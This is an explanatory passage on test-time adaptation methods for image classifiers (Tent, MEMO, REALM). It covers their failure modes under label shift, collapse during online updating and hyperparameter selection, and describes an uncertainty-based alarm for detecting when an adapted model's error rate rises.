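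A shift in class frequencies can cause even larger losses. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested methods on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with strong label shift. Recomputing the normalization statistics raised the error from 7.8% to 77.8%, and Tent had errors of over 76%. If most images in a batch show ships, the new statistics reflect the ships as well as the camera, so normalization removes some of the signal that identifies ships.

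MEMO's error in that test was 0.1%, but Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to choose how much to adapt the model. For a method that adapts to one image at a time, this can mean stopping at whichever step happens to give the right answer, so the figure is a poor guide to MEMO's accuracy in use.

Updating the model doesn't reliably stop it from relying on misleading cues either. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background correlates with the type of bird, but this correlation doesn't hold for some groups of test images. On the worst group, MEMO raised the error from 29.1% to 34.3%, while another adaptation method, T3A, lowered it to 22.3%.

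### When updates accumulate

MEMO restores the original weights after every image. When Zhang and colleagues let the changes accumulate, the model tended to predict the same class for every image with very high confidence. Such predictions are useless, but they minimize the objective because entropy is zero when predictions are identical and fully confident.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the error over CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1, Office-Home and PACS. It was 34.0% without adaptation, 31.5% with MEMO when the model was restored after each image, and 66.6% with MEMO running online.

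Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023) found in *REALM* that both Tent and MEMO collapse in this way when they adapt online to single images. They trace the problem to a few early images with high entropy, which produce large and unreliable updates. Some methods skip such images, filtering whole inputs by confidence instead of views. This makes collapse less likely, but the model gets fewer updates at the start and possibly none from the hardest classes. REALM reduces the influence of these images gradually instead of discarding them.

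### Choosing the settings

Test-time adaptation requires choosing at least a learning rate and a number of steps, and a bad choice can lower accuracy more than the shift does. On CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, Zhao and colleagues varied only these two settings for Tent and got accuracies between 14.5% and 73.7%.

Labels don't fully solve the problem when the model adapts online. Zhao and colleagues used true labels to pick the best version of the model for each batch. Accuracy rose on the first few batches and then fell quickly, because the best model for one batch can be a bad starting point for the next. They conclude that the settings are very hard to choose without prior knowledge of the shift.

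Zhang and colleagues chose MEMO's settings using labeled images with four extra types of corruption, then reused those settings for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. This avoids tuning on the test images, but settings suited to noise and blur may not suit paintings.

*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing settings without test labels. These worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only consistently good methods used some supervision, either a few labelled test images or the original training data.

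*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports more encouraging results. It finds that after adaptation, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data tend to follow a straight line, as does agreement between pairs of models. One can measure agreement without labels and use it to estimate the line for accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, for example, models selected this way were within one percentage point of the best. The method still needs a collection of shifted inputs and several adapted models, and it depends on the line holding for the new shift.

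### Monitoring the model in use

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alarm that goes off when an adapted model has become too inaccurate. The alarm needs labelled examples from the familiar setting but none from the new one.

The idea is to estimate the error rate from the share of uncertain predictions. Call a prediction uncertain if its highest class probability is below a threshold. Every error is either uncertain or confident, so

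$$\text{error}=\text{uncertain}-\text{uncertain but right}+\text{confident but wrong}.$$

Without labels, one can count only the uncertain predictions. Schirmer and colleagues therefore take the share of uncertain but correct predictions from the familiar data and leave out the share of confident errors. This gives a lower bound on the error, provided that the share of uncertain but correct predictions has risen by no more than the share of confident errors.

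Suppose 8% of predictions on familiar data are uncertain but right, and 35% of predictions in use are uncertain. The error rate in use is then at least 27%. The actual method also allows for random variation, and it raises an alarm only when this lower bound exceeds the error rate on familiar data by a chosen margin, which was 5 percentage points in most tests. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm within a chosen limit of 20%.

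In tests with four adaptation methods, the alarm went off within 25 steps on ImageNet-C images with the strongest Gaussian noise and did not go off on ordinary ImageNet images. It also went off when Schirmer and colleagues gave Tent a learning rate so high that the model collapsed to a single class.

The alarm is weakest when the model is confidently wrong. If only 12% of predictions during deployment are uncertain, the lower limit on the error rate is 4%, even if the true rate is 40%. Schirmer and colleagues saw a related failure with methods that adapt only the final layer. Confidence varied too little between inputs, and the alarm missed severe shifts until they replaced confidence with a measure of how far an input's features are from those typical of each class.

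Checking the assumption behind the alarm also requires labels from the new setting. The assumption held in nearly all their tests, but the one lasting violation occurred when a model that had not adapted was tested on the noisiest images. Their procedure resets the uncertainty threshold only when the model changes. Plain test-time augmentation keeps the model fixed, so it would need another way to set the threshold or some labelled inputs from the new setting.
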